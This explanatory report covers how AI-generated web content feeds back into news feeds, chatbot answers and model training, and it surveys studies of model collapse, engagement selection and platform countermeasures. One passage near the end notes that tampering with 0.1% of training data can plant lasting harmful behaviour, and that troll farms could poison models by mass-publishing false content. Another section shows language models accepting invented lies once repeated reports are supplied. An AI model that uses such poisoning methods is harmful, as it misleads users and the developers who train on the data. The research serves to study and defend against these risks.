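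This case is compatible with Dolezal and colleagues' finding that the web has not become measurably less accurate, because they gave every sampled page equal weight, regardless of readership. One false story about driving licences for people over 62 had an estimated 41 million views on Discover, but in a sample like theirs it would count the same as a page with no readers.

### Copies that look like confirmation

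Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and that a news site is three times as likely to publish it if it is true than if it is false. One report should raise the chance to 25%, and three independent reports should raise it to 75%. If the second and third sites copied the first, the chance should stay at 25%. A reader who finds the bus-pass story on dozens of sites cannot easily tell whether they reported it independently or copied it.

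Language models can mistake copies of a claim for independent confirmation. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave models 80 lies about invented people, accompanied by reports from invented outlets. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the lies with one report and 90% with three identical reports from different outlets. Meta's Llama 3.2 went from 6% to 71%. With ten copies, the rates fell to 50% for phi4 and 44% for Llama 3.2.

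The number of outlets mattered as well as the number of copies. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the lies and phi4 accepted 62%. Spreading a story across many web addresses, as the bus-pass sites did, could therefore make it more persuasive to some models. Telling the models that the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to phi4 or Llama, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected or declined to endorse every lie when told this.

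Software that removes duplicates helps only if it can detect them. Metales and colleagues' text-matching detector caught 92% of articles whose credit, first line and last third had been removed, but none of those that three language models had reworded. A second test, which checks whether a report adds any new names, caught most of these rewrites. When both tests were used and only one report was kept from each group of copies, phi4 accepted 14% of the lies that spread through rewrites, down from around 60%. The second test detected only 17% of naturally occurring articles that drew on a shared source, which means that much ordinary copying would still get through.

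Some newspapers already publish articles that repeat another article's content in different words and appear to be machine-written. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that a detector labelled 14.3% of reworded articles as AI-generated, compared with 3.1% of exact copies.

Search and recommendation systems face a similar problem if they count copies as separate coverage when choosing top stories. But the experiments by Metales and colleagues did not test search rankings or human readers. The false AI Overviews also don't prove that repetition caused the errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, accepted 93% of the lies after a single report.

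### Effects on readers and publishers

Many readers believe that the web has become less reliable. In Dolezal and colleagues' survey of American adults, 83% agreed that individual writing styles were disappearing, and a majority said they were seeing more false information as AI content spread. The published figure for false information is 75%, but the shares who agreed, disagreed and had no view add up to 110%, so the correct figure may be 65%. People who seldom used AI were more likely to hold these beliefs. The researchers suggest that readers may start to discount true information too, but the survey didn't test this.

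Older readers may be especially exposed to machine-made articles. Pensions, bus passes and licences for the over-60s are topics chosen for them, and in the French audience panel described earlier, people aged 65 or over made up a larger share of visitors to machine-made sites than to ordinary news sites. The choice of topics may explain part of that difference, even if older people are no easier to fool.

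Publishers depend heavily on Google's Discover feed, which these sites target. By August 2025, Discover supplied more than two-thirds of the traffic that Google sent to the largest news sites, according to figures Waugh cites from the analytics company Chartbeat. Coles worries that a feed full of invented stories leaves less space and money for real ones. In the French panel, news sites would have gained less than 3% in page views even if they had received every view that the machine-made sites got. The loss could be much larger for a publisher that relies on Discover for most of its readers.

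### Reasons for less alarm

Those French visits were also short, and most visitors read ordinary news on the same day. Buyers of 3D models also spent little on AI-generated ones. Visokay and colleagues found much less AI text on .gov and .edu sites than on .com sites, so someone checking a rule on an official page is less likely to find machine-written text. A brief visit could still do harm, because a reader can absorb a false headline about a pension in a few seconds.

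Copying was also common in news before language models. In a sample of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of this duplication came from news agencies, shared ownership and syndication. They also cite Lewis and colleagues, who found in 2008 that most articles in British national newspapers relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or public-relations material.

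Machine rewriting could make news coverage more varied. Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, simulated this by replacing between 10 and 50% of 104,761 Danish articles from 2022 with AI rewrites of others on the same topic. Coverage became more varied because so much of the original came from one news agency. When they first removed the articles that relied on agency copy, the same kind of rewriting made coverage more alike. About half of the gain in variety came from instructing the model to make its version different, which a pipeline's operator might not do.

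The simulation kept the topics fixed, so it can't show whether pipelines would converge on fewer of them. In the simulation, one model's rewrites left out named people, places and organisations at more than twice the rate of human journalists adapting the same sources. Variety is therefore a limited measure of quality, since a rewritten article can differ more from the rest of the coverage and still be harder to check because it no longer names whoever made the claim.

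## What happens when models are trained on content selected by engagement

The slowest of the three loops is recursive training, in which new models learn partly from text that earlier models wrote. In most experiments, each new model learns from a random sample of an earlier model's output. On the web, however, text that gets clicks and votes is more likely to be copied, linked to and kept online, so engagement can affect what later models learn. Random sampling already loses some content, and selection by engagement changes which content remains.

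### Why rare content disappears

A model can't learn about a subject that its training sample leaves out. Suppose a collection of 1,000 articles includes one about a rare disease. A model learns the mix of subjects perfectly and writes 1,000 new articles at random from that mix. The next model learns only from those articles. The chance that none of them covers the disease is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%. If none does, no later model in the chain can learn about the disease.

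Luck can also raise the number of articles about the disease, but a subject that falls to zero articles never returns, so the number of lost subjects can only grow. After ten generations, the chance that a subject has vanished is about 84% if it began with one article, 18% if it began with ten, and almost zero if it began with 100. This calculation leaves out the errors that real models also make when learning the mix.

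Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues popularized the term "model collapse" for this process in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They found that models trained on earlier models' output gradually lost information about the original data, starting with rare content, and could end up producing meaningless text. Later critics focused on the scenario in which each new model learns only from the previous model's output.

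### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that new text on the web usually adds to the old text rather than replacing it. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, later models became worse at predicting the original kind of story. By the eighth round, one was writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, prediction error stayed level or fell.

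The larger collection was not the main reason, because models trained on equally large collections of only new machine-written stories still got worse, though more slowly. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also written the "original" stories, so the experiment supports keeping a fixed starting collection and doesn't show that people have to write it.

The researchers explain the result with a much simpler model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let E be the error of the first fit. If each round's data replaces the last, the error after n rounds is about nE. If the data accumulates, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the total and adds about E/n² to the squared error, so the error stays below

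E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = (π²/6)E ≈ 1.64E

After ten rounds, the error is 10E with replacement and about 1.55E with accumulation. For entirely machine-made collections that grow at the same rate, the error is about 2.9E and grows without limit in later rounds.

A model can get worse even when its error stays limited. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that accumulation can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues generated pictures of faces with accumulated data, the error still rose slowly, and the pictures lost details such as glasses and accessories. They define collapse as error that grows without limit, so by their definition the face generator had not collapsed. Someone who defines collapse as the loss of rare content could reasonably say that it had begun to.

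Accumulating data also increases the compute needed for each round of training. Training each model on a fixed-size sample of everything collected so far takes less. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, consider this method closest to what developers do, because published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi models show developers reusing old datasets and adding new ones. Another remedy for collapse, according to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), is to add fresh real data in every round.

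### Models that learn from one another

The web contains the output of many models, and a model might learn something useful from another's text. Vu and colleagues tested this with two copies of Llama 3.2, a small open model. They trained one on science questions, the other on school mathematics, and both on some of the same books. Each copy then trained for 15 rounds on a mixture of its starting data and text that both copies had written.

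The table shows how the copies' prediction error changed between the first round and the last. Lower is better.

| Machine-made share of the data | Science copy on mathematics | Mathematics copy on science | Mathematics copy on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 4.2 | 1.2 → 1.2 |
| Half | 2.0 → 1.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 1.2 → 1.3 |
| All | 2.0 → 1.8 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 1.2 → 1.9 |

When half the training data was machine-made, each copy improved at the other's subject and lost little or nothing at its own. The copies also became more alike. The similarity of their answers to science prompts rose from 0.73 to 0.88. When the copies exchanged no text, it fell to 0.70.

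The benefit came from private data that only one copy had seen. Many commercial models were trained on the same web pages, books and Wikipedia articles, so one model's output contains less that is new to another. Pipelines that follow a trend signal are also a poor way to pass on specialised knowledge, because they publish mostly on subjects that are already popular.

### What selection adds

Midjourney, an image generator, makes four pictures for each request, and the user can pick one to enlarge. The training dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of what happens when people's choices determine which outputs the next generative model learns from.

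Each item x has a reward, r(x), which measures how much users like it. A user who sees several candidates picks each one with a probability proportional to e^r(x). If there are very many candidates per choice, the next model produces x with probability

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · e^r(x) / Z

where pₜ(x) is the current model's probability of producing x, and Z is the average of e^r over everything the current model produces. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

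Suppose a model writes angry and calm articles equally often, and angry ones get a reward of 1 while calm ones get 0. One round multiplies the angry share by e, about 2.72, and the calm share by 1, giving 1.36 and 0.50, which rescale to 73% and 27%. The angry share rises to 88% after a second round and 95% after a third. Selection is weaker when users choose from fewer articles. One round raises the angry share from 50% to 68% if they choose from four articles, and to 62% if they choose from two.

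Here, content gains share because people like it, even if it starts out rare, whereas in the earlier share equation a topic gained share by already being ahead. If angry articles start as 1% of the output, they reach about 60% after five rounds with many candidates.

Ferbach and colleagues show that this process is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Training on selected output for t rounds has the same effect as using a penalty of weight 1/t, so the penalty weakens with each round. Developers who train on web content selected by engagement could therefore unintentionally tune a model to please an audience, which El and Zou did deliberately.

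Selecting for one quality can also change the mix of subjects. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on its own pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as planes and cats. They favoured the pictures that a classification program recognised with the most confidence, whatever they showed. Over ten rounds, the mix became increasingly uneven because the program was more confident about some kinds than others. An engagement filter could likewise change which topics a model writes about, even if nobody chose them.

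### How much original data helps

Mixing original data into every round stops the favoured kind from taking over completely. If a fraction m of the training set is original data, the next model's probabilities are m times the original ones plus (1 − m) times the selected ones. The table applies this to the angry and calm articles, assuming an even split in the original data and many candidates per choice.

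| Original data in each round | Where the split settles |
|---|---|
| None | 100:0 |
| 10% | 92:8 |
| 50% | 67:33 |
| 90% | 53:47 |

Even a training set that is half original data ends up with twice as many angry articles as calm ones. The model trained on it no longer reflects what people originally wrote, although it hasn't collapsed.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model stays within a fixed distance of the original data if selected output makes up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of candidates per choice. Midjourney offers four pictures per choice, so the limit is a quarter of the training set. If only one article in 500 is selected, the limit is 0.2%. These limits are conservative, since the splits in the table stay well short of 100:0 even when selected text makes up a far larger share of the training set.

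Fake engagement makes the problem harder. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds in image tests that a limited amount of real data doesn't undo the damage from manipulated selection. In the formula, bots change the reward, so each round moves the model towards whatever the bots were programmed to click.

### When tastes follow the output

The formula assumes that people's tastes stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. An early lead then matters again. Without original data, almost any kind of content can take over if it starts far enough ahead in both the output and people's tastes.

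They tested this on the same ten kinds of picture, using software to simulate the users. When the simulated users initially preferred planes, planes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% over 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% original data in each round, both runs stayed close to an even mix of 10% per kind. With 50% original data, four of the less favoured kinds ended at 6 to 8% each.

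Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough original data, every starting point leads to the same result. But even at a fairly mild selection setting of 1 (the image tests used 5), their proof covers only training sets with less than about 0.3% machine-made data. The image tests suggest much more is tolerable in practice. No real users took part, so the tests can't show how quickly people's tastes drift, or whether those tastes recover as Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume.

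### Training on popular posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested what models learn from posts that real users had made popular. From a million Twitter posts, they selected those with fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. For comparison, they selected posts with more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Each set had 1.22 million tokens.

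The researchers further trained four open models on these posts, then briefly trained them to follow instructions. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. In the reasoning test, the model answers school science questions step by step. In the long-text test, it must find and combine information in a long passage. The risk score rises when the model complies with harmful requests.

| Extra training text | Reasoning | Long text | Risk |
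|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, ignored posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% short, popular posts | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% short, popular posts | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% short, popular posts | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| General web text | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |

In the rows with 20 to 80% popular posts, the rest are long, ignored posts. Larger shares of popular posts generally did more harm, but a 20% share did almost none.

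Training on random posts also did considerable harm, accounting for 13.3 of the 18.7 points between popular and ignored posts on the long-text test and 15.1 of the 20.8 points on risk. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from training on tweets, popular or not, most of which are short. Popularity mattered more for reasoning, where the model trained on short, popular posts scored almost ten points below the one trained on random posts.

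A separate test supports this. When the researchers selected posts by popularity alone, reasoning scores fell by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 when they selected by length alone. Length affected risk far more than popularity did. The model trained on short, popular posts skipped the reasoning altogether in 75% of its wrong answers, compared with 30% for a model trained on posts that were merely short.

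The size of the effect depended heavily on the model and the training settings. In Qwen3 4B, the newest of the four models, the reasoning score fell only from 90.3 to 86.4 and the long-text score from 94.1 to 93.3. With Llama, making each training step a tenth as large reduced the long-text gap from 18.7 points to 4.3, but the model also learned less from the posts.

The paper also reports that training on popular posts increased "dark traits" such as psychopathy, as measured by a multiple-choice test. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 out of 100, but training on ignored posts alone raised it to 39.7. Qwen2.5 7B's score never exceeded 3. These results are weak evidence about how popular posts affect models in general.

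More instruction training repaired only part of the damage. After training on nearly five times as much instruction text as popular posts, Llama's reasoning score was still 17 points below the original. But the experiment gave the model the posts in concentrated form at the end of its training. If a developer mixed the same 1.22 million tokens into Llama 3's original 15 trillion, they would make up less than one ten-millionth of the training data.

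The posts date from 2021 to 2023, so people probably wrote most of them. The experiment is therefore evidence about text selected by engagement, not about machine-made text.

### Which kinds of text drift most

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on text from Twitter, Reddit or Wikipedia. They added each model's output to a growing pool, along with new human texts, and trained the next model on 4,000 texts from the pool. They repeated this for 20 generations.

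With tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when machine-made text was one-sixteenth of the additions. They fell noticeably at an eighth and further at a quarter, and the losses levelled off at about a half. Keeping all the original text in the pool as new text accumulated did not prevent these losses when each model saw only a sample of the pool.

To find out why some text drifts more, the researchers divided their data into 800 groups of similar texts and ran two chains on each. Groups tended to lose less quality if they covered a wider range of meanings or if a language model had rated them as better written, and more if they had a more varied vocabulary or longer texts. These are correlations, and the vocabulary result is surprising because people often associate a varied vocabulary with good writing.

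If pipelines that follow trends narrow the range of subjects, these results suggest that their output would be unusually likely to harm models trained on it. A varied vocabulary would not prevent this, since Xing and colleagues found that popular posts did more harm than ignored ones even though their vocabulary was about as varied.

The damage mostly stayed within one kind of text. Kovač and colleagues also trained models on Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia text together and checked whether the properties of one source predicted losses in another. Only three of the 72 possible links between different sources were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. Training on many poor machine-made posts might therefore make a model worse at writing posts without much affecting the encyclopedia articles it writes.

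Recursive training did not always make content more extreme. In chains that began with tweets by American senators, strongly left-wing and right-wing posts gradually gave way to neutral ones. These chains had no engagement filter. The selection formula suggests that a filter favoring angry political posts could have made the content more extreme instead.

The models were small, the texts were in English, and another language model judged their quality. People also had no chance to reject a bad model, whereas a developer would do so before release.

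### Whether this reaches commercial models

Outsiders can't measure how much machine-made text the leading models learn from, because developers since 2023 have generally not reported what their training data contains, according to Vu and colleagues. By the estimate discussed earlier, about a quarter of the pages in Common Crawl contain AI-written or AI-edited text, and developers have used that archive to train several well-known models.

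Model developers filter web text before training on it, and engagement has been one of the filters. OpenAI built WebText, the training set for GPT-2, from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma. In 2019 this was an easy way to find pages that some people had thought worth reading. Today the same rule could admit machine-made pages that bots had upvoted.

Other filters score the text itself. FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset, keeps web pages that a program rates as educational. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes training six open models further on the dataset's highest-rated pages from 2024 and 2025. Such a filter should remove most celebrity gossip, but it could keep a fluent machine-written guide that repeats the same facts as many others. FineWeb-Edu also deliberately keeps copies of a page from different crawls, so a page that stays online can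 appear several times.

Filters that use language models may share the preference for machine-made text described earlier. In *Model Autophagy Analysis to Explicate Self-consumption within Human-AI Interactions* (Yang, Ali and colleagues, 2024), six models and 50 people graded answers written by models and by people. The models tended to overrate their own answers and undervalue human ones. All six models are now several generations old, and newer ones may grade more fairly.

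Crude junk is easier to remove. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) tests a selection method called RISE on 50,000 texts, of which 5,000 were good and the rest were junk, such as short fragments and texts full of links. Of the 5,000 texts that RISE picked, 87.6% were good, compared with 65.1% for a rival method. But this junk looks much less like good writing than a pipeline's articles do.

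A rough calculation suggests why machine-made pages may not have done obvious damage. If a quarter of a developer's new web text is machine-made, and new web text is a fifth of the training set, with the rest human writing from before 2022, then machine-made text is 5% of the total. That is below the one-sixteenth (about 6%) that hardly affected the tweets in Kovač and colleagues' chains. These proportions are invented, and the comparison between small models and commercial ones is loose. The machine-made share would rise as developers add more recent text.

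Deliberately manipulating a model takes much less text. Xing and colleagues cite a study in which tampering with 0.1% of the training data was enough to plant harmful behaviour that survived later training. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) warns that troll farms could bias models this way by publishing large amounts of false content for developers to collect as training data.

Machine-made text can also be good training material. Microsoft's Phi models were trained partly on "textbooks" that other models had written for the purpose. Under the selection formula, each round strengthens whatever the reward measures, which helps explain why this can work. If only correct solutions to mathematics problems are kept, correct solutions become more common with each round. Selecting for clicks makes clickable content more common in the same way.

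Leading models have kept improving at reasoning, programming and mathematics while the AI-written share of the web has grown. This is good evidence against a general collapse so far, but weaker evidence against a loss of rare content. Better training methods and more computing power could raise test scores even as a model lost some obscure subjects or unusual ways of writing. Different models give similar answers to open-ended questions, which is consistent with such a loss but also with the models having been trained on the same human text.

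### Chatbots that search the web

Machine-made pages can affect a chatbot's answers long before anyone trains a new model on them. When a user asks about recent events, many chatbots search the web, put text from some of the results into the model's prompt, and have the model write an answer with links to the sources. Claims from a false article can therefore appear in an answer as soon as the search engine indexes the article. The false bus-pass rule in Google's AI Overviews may be an example.

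How often this happens depends on the search results. He and Govindan found machine-written sites among Bing's first ten results for how-to questions. If those sites were spread evenly over the ten positions, a chatbot that read only the first three results would encounter one for at least 13% of the questions. Graphite's contrasting result for ChatGPT suggests that some chatbots may filter their sources better than Bing does.

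The chatbot then has to judge the pages it finds, and in experiments by Metales and colleagues, some models mistook copies for confirmation. If a pipeline uses the chatbot's answer to write a new article, the next search may find that article as one more apparent source. This loop involves no training. Repeated rewriting may also soon stop changing the text. When Yang and colleagues had models rewrite the same texts repeatedly, the texts hardly changed after the fourth round.

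Through this route, an article with ten visitors could reach thousands of people in a chatbot's answers, and most of them might never open the link. The operator would then get little traffic or advertising income, and a pipeline that chooses topics by its own page views might drop the subject. But some operators already write pages so that chatbots will use them as sources, a practice called generative engine optimisation. DoubleVerify links the recent growth in low-quality AI sites to this practice.

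## What happened when platforms tried to break the loop

A platform can interrupt a content pipeline at four points. It can keep the pipeline's items out of a feed or search index (entry), show them to fewer people (ranking), refuse to pay for them (payment), or tell users what they are looking at (labelling). Google, YouTube, Meta, LinkedIn and Deezer have each tried at least one of these. Most of the evidence comes from comparing the periods before and after a change, but over those periods generated text also got cheaper and more people went into the business.

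### Google's rules of March 2024

On 5 March 2024, Google added three practices to its definition of search spam (*What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*, 2024). Scaled content abuse means generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings. Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed web address so that low-value pages benefit from its old reputation, which is the first step in the method Manach described. Site reputation abuse means putting another company's pages on a respected site with little oversight from the site's owner, and the rule against it took effect that May. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results.

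Google's rule on scaled content builds on an older one against automatically generated text. It covers human writers as well as software, because Google could no longer always tell which had produced a page. Whether a site breaks the rule depends on the publisher's purpose, which Google has to infer from what the site does.

Google published one measured result, in *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024). In April, it reported 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content in its search results, compared with the 40% reduction it had expected. Google measured this itself, using its own definition of low quality. The figure also includes the effects of ranking work that began in 2022, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the new rules. The reduction is relative, so it could mean a fall from 20% of results to 11%, or from 2% to 1.1%.

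In 2026 heavily machine-written pages still appeared in Google's results, though they did worse than others. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, ran its own AI detector on about 100,000 pages for *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)*. It found signs that Google had indexed 49% of the pages with the least AI text and 40% of those with the most. Both figures are minimums, as Search Engine Journal points out, so only the gap between them is informative. Pages with little or moderate AI text also appeared in search results two to three times as often as heavily machine-written ones. But Google's rules may not explain these differences, because sites full of AI text may also be newer or have fewer links.

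Daniliants' *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search* summarises an experiment that put 2,000 unedited AI articles on 20 domains with no reputation. Google indexed 71% of them within 36 days, and they appeared in search results 122,000 times in the first month. By the third month only 3% were still in the top 100 results. Daniliants doesn't mention a comparison group of human-written articles, so the drop may have been due to the domains' lack of reputation rather than the writing.

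In that first month, each article appeared in search an average of 61 times. If 1% of those appearances led to a click, the whole set would have earned about $24 at two cents a view. Generating it would have cost $80 at four cents an article, so an operator relying on search alone would have lost money. A demotion in the third month would do much less harm to a pipeline that gets its readers on the day a story breaks.

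### The fix for Discover

In November 2025 Google told Waugh that it was "actively working on a fix" for the type of spam behind the false stories about bus passes and television licences, but it gave no date. The licence story alone had been visible to 2.95 million people.

Google had banned the use of expired domains 20 months earlier, and a statement from December 2026 may explain why they still worked in Discover. *Google Discover Combats AI Slop With Search Signals* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that, according to a Google slide from an event in Zurich, Discover had been aligned with the search signals that target AI slop. A year earlier, Google had described Discover as having "minimal alignment to Search ranking". If so, a site that search had demoted could still do well in the feed. *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* (Southern, 2026) reports that the slides also show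 an eligibility check, which filters out policy violations and low-quality content before they enter the feed.

On 5 February, Google (2026) announced an update to how Discover ranks articles. It was meant to reduce sensational content and show more from sites with expertise in a subject, starting with English-language users in the United States. The only result Google cites is from its own testing, in which people found Discover more useful.

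In France, the monthly audience of machine-made news sites rose by almost half between October 2025 and April 2026, though researchers may have been measuring more sites by then. Manach's list of French sites had passed 4,000 by mid-2025, according to Press Gazette's *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites*. The list had 8,300 sites when Google promised the fix and about 20,000 a year later.

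Fraudulent sites also got into Discover. PYMNTS's *AI Fake News Found Its Perfect Home in Google Discover* describes an operation called Pushpaganda, which the security company HUMAN Security exposed in 2026. Its 113 domains used generated articles to appear in Discover, then asked visitors to allow browser notifications. Anyone who agreed began receiving fake arrest warrants and bank alerts, which removing the articles from Discover would not have stopped. In their peak week, the domains generated 240 million bid requests, which are offers of advertising space. Some came from a script that made idle browser tabs cycle through the operators' pages. PYMNTS doesn't date that week, which may have come before the November fix. Google blocked the operation after HUMAN Security gave it the list of domains.

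None of this shows that the fix failed. Suppose operators double their output of fake stories and a filter stops 30% of them. Readers would then see 40% more fake stories than before, instead of 100% more. Output does seem to have grown. Position Zéro's *Google prépare-t-il une mise à jour majeure de son algorithme ?* (2026) reports that a Google analyst attributed the many spam updates of 2026 to the rising volume of new pages. Google also promised the fix in response to false stories in Britain, but the audience figures come from France.

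Google could measure the effect directly by leaving a filter off for a small random group of users. Outsiders had a weaker test of the February update because it reached Americans first. If sensational stories had declined only in the US, the update would have been the most likely cause. A site's traffic alone is weak evidence, since Discover was also moving publishers' posts down in favour of content from X and YouTube, as Tobitt reports.

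Google took a more visible step in November 2026, when it removed nine French sites of AI-generated articles from Discover overnight. Le Fil IA's *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that these sites had supplied about 2% of the articles Discover showed in France, an estimate from 1492.vision, an independent dashboard that tracks the feed. In an email to one publisher, Google cited large-scale content abuse and cloaking, which means showing search engines a different page from the one readers see. Other such sites could have taken their place, so the removal doesn't show that readers saw less AI-generated material.

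Le Fil IA is itself a content pipeline, though an openly labelled one. Its software summarised an article from Next, and a second model checked the sources. No person read the result before publication, so the details deserve some caution.

### Cutting off the money

YouTube's main measure is a rule on which videos can earn money. On 15 July 2025 it changed the rule's name from "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content" and clarified that it covers mass-produced videos, which YouTube says had never qualified for payment. A company spokesperson called the change a "minor update" in Digiday's *YouTube’s AI slop crackdown has creators concerned, marketers cheering*. More detailed rules took effect on 16 July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026). Neither version bans AI-generated video.

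The current rules deny payment to channels whose videos feel interchangeable, copy existing formats too closely or rely on emotionally manipulative formulas. They allow a creator to build on a popular format with an original angle. Garilao's kitten videos could be accepted or rejected under these rules. A series with recurring characters qualifies for payment if each episode has its own story, but not if the characters keep meeting the same situation with the same outcome.

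Another rule denies payment to channels where an AI-generated persona poses as an expert on health, law, money or politics. It doesn't obviously cover an actor who reads a machine-written script, which gives an operator like Virelox a reason to spend $26 on a presenter.

YouTube's reviewers can't watch every video, so they may concentrate on a channel's newest and most viewed ones. That approach makes sense for policing pipelines, which earn most of their money from a few hits. The published rules don't include figures on their effect. Caleb Chan's network was still publishing months after he said he had lost nearly all his channels. Semafor has since reported that YouTube was cracking down on "ghost creators".

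Payment rules may also do the least harm to producers with the lowest costs. Suppose a hit earns $200, as in the earlier calculation, and enforcement removes 90% of that on average. The table shows how often an item would have to be a hit to cover its costs.

| Item | Before enforcement | After losing 90% of income |
|---|---|---|
| NewsEngine article | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| AutoBait slideshow | 1 in 89 | about 1 in 9 |
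| Demand Media article, 2009 | 1 in 11 | about 9 in 10 |
| Virelox video, presenter only | 1 in 7 | cannot break even |

An operator who pays people would have to give up long before one whose articles cost four cents.

Meta announced in July 2025 that Facebook accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's posts would temporarily lose access to its payment programmes and reach fewer users. This rule against copying might not affect viewers of the influencer Gyan Abhishek, who taught them to generate a new image resembling a popular one.

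Advertisers can act without a platform's help by refusing to advertise on sites named in a blocklist. Blocklists work only for advertisers who use them and only against sites that someone has already found. The rise in ad requests that DoubleVerify recorded during 2026 doesn't show whether blocking works, because a page sends a request whether or not anyone buys the space. Sites are also easy to replace. In *Google Discover fixing fake AI spam problem*, Schwartz describes a pattern in which Google removes one fake site and another appears.

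### Labels and filters

LinkedIn introduced a button marked "Seems Like AI Slop" in July 2026, according to 404 Media's *AI Slop* page. The button lets users report suspected AI content, but each report is another reaction the platform can count, and it can come from a bot or from someone who simply dislikes the post.

In October 2026, Deezer announced a setting that lets listeners filter out AI tracks, which it already excluded from its recommendations. Web users have had to rely on third-party tools. The French news site Next offers a free browser extension that warns readers when they open a site on its list of those with AI-generated articles. Slop Evader, by the artist Tega Brain, shows only web content from before ChatGPT's release, so it also hides everything people have written since.

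Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Anyone who publishes generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that a machine produced it. This disclosure isn't required if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An article about bus passes written and published entirely by software would need a label, but a story about an actor's outfit might not count as a matter of public interest.

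### Changing the trend signal

The measures so far act on items or their publishers. A platform could also change what pipelines read when they choose a topic. On 21 July 2025 YouTube replaced its Trending page with Charts. This removed one shared list, but the charts are also ranked lists that a pipeline can easily read.

Some services can already discount machine engagement. Deezer, for example, excludes plays it considers fraudulent from its royalty calculations. But in the share equation, removing the fake clicks after topic A has taken over changes nothing, because by then the pipelines are copying one another.

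A record of who made each item would help more here, because the platform could then give pipeline articles less weight. In the equation, that weight was 0.8 and A settled near 86%. Cutting the weight to 0.7 lowers A only to 75%, but at 0.6, A loses its majority after about ten rounds and ends near 19%. A modest cut could therefore look like a failure in a before-and-after comparison when a slightly larger one would have worked. The larger cut can also overshoot. At 0.6, the pipelines concentrate on B, and A ends with less than half of the 40% share that readers want.

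This remedy depends on knowing which articles come from pipelines. Google research suggests that filters that check only content may no longer be enough (Montti, 2026, *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected*). Machine-readable marks would help identify output from models whose makers add them, but pipeline operators have good reason to remove them.

Milli and colleagues partially tested ranking by stated preference. They used Twitter users' answers to estimate what such a feed would contain, but the feed never went live, so writers had no chance to adapt to it.

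Coles, the consultant who spotted the false stories in Britain, wants Discover to keep out newly re-registered domains or return to showing only trusted publishers. A waiting period for re-registered domains would have delayed "mountainbrooksolarproject". But at the price 404 Media paid for domain registration and hosting, waiting six months would cost a site's owner only about $30, which 1,500 views at two cents each would earn back. A waiting period would also have missed at least four of the nine sites that Google removed in France, because a subcontractor ran them on web addresses belonging to the newspapers *Ouest-France* and *20 Minutes*.

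### Costs for honest publishers

Nearly every remedy risks penalising people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written articles, and a platform acts only when the detector flags at least three of a site's ten latest articles. If the errors are independent, the platform will wrongly penalise about one honest site in 8,800. But a writer whose plain style causes one false flag will probably be flagged again, so the true rate could be much higher, and the same few people would be penalised repeatedly. Such mistakes can be expensive, because YouTube can withdraw payment from a whole channel.

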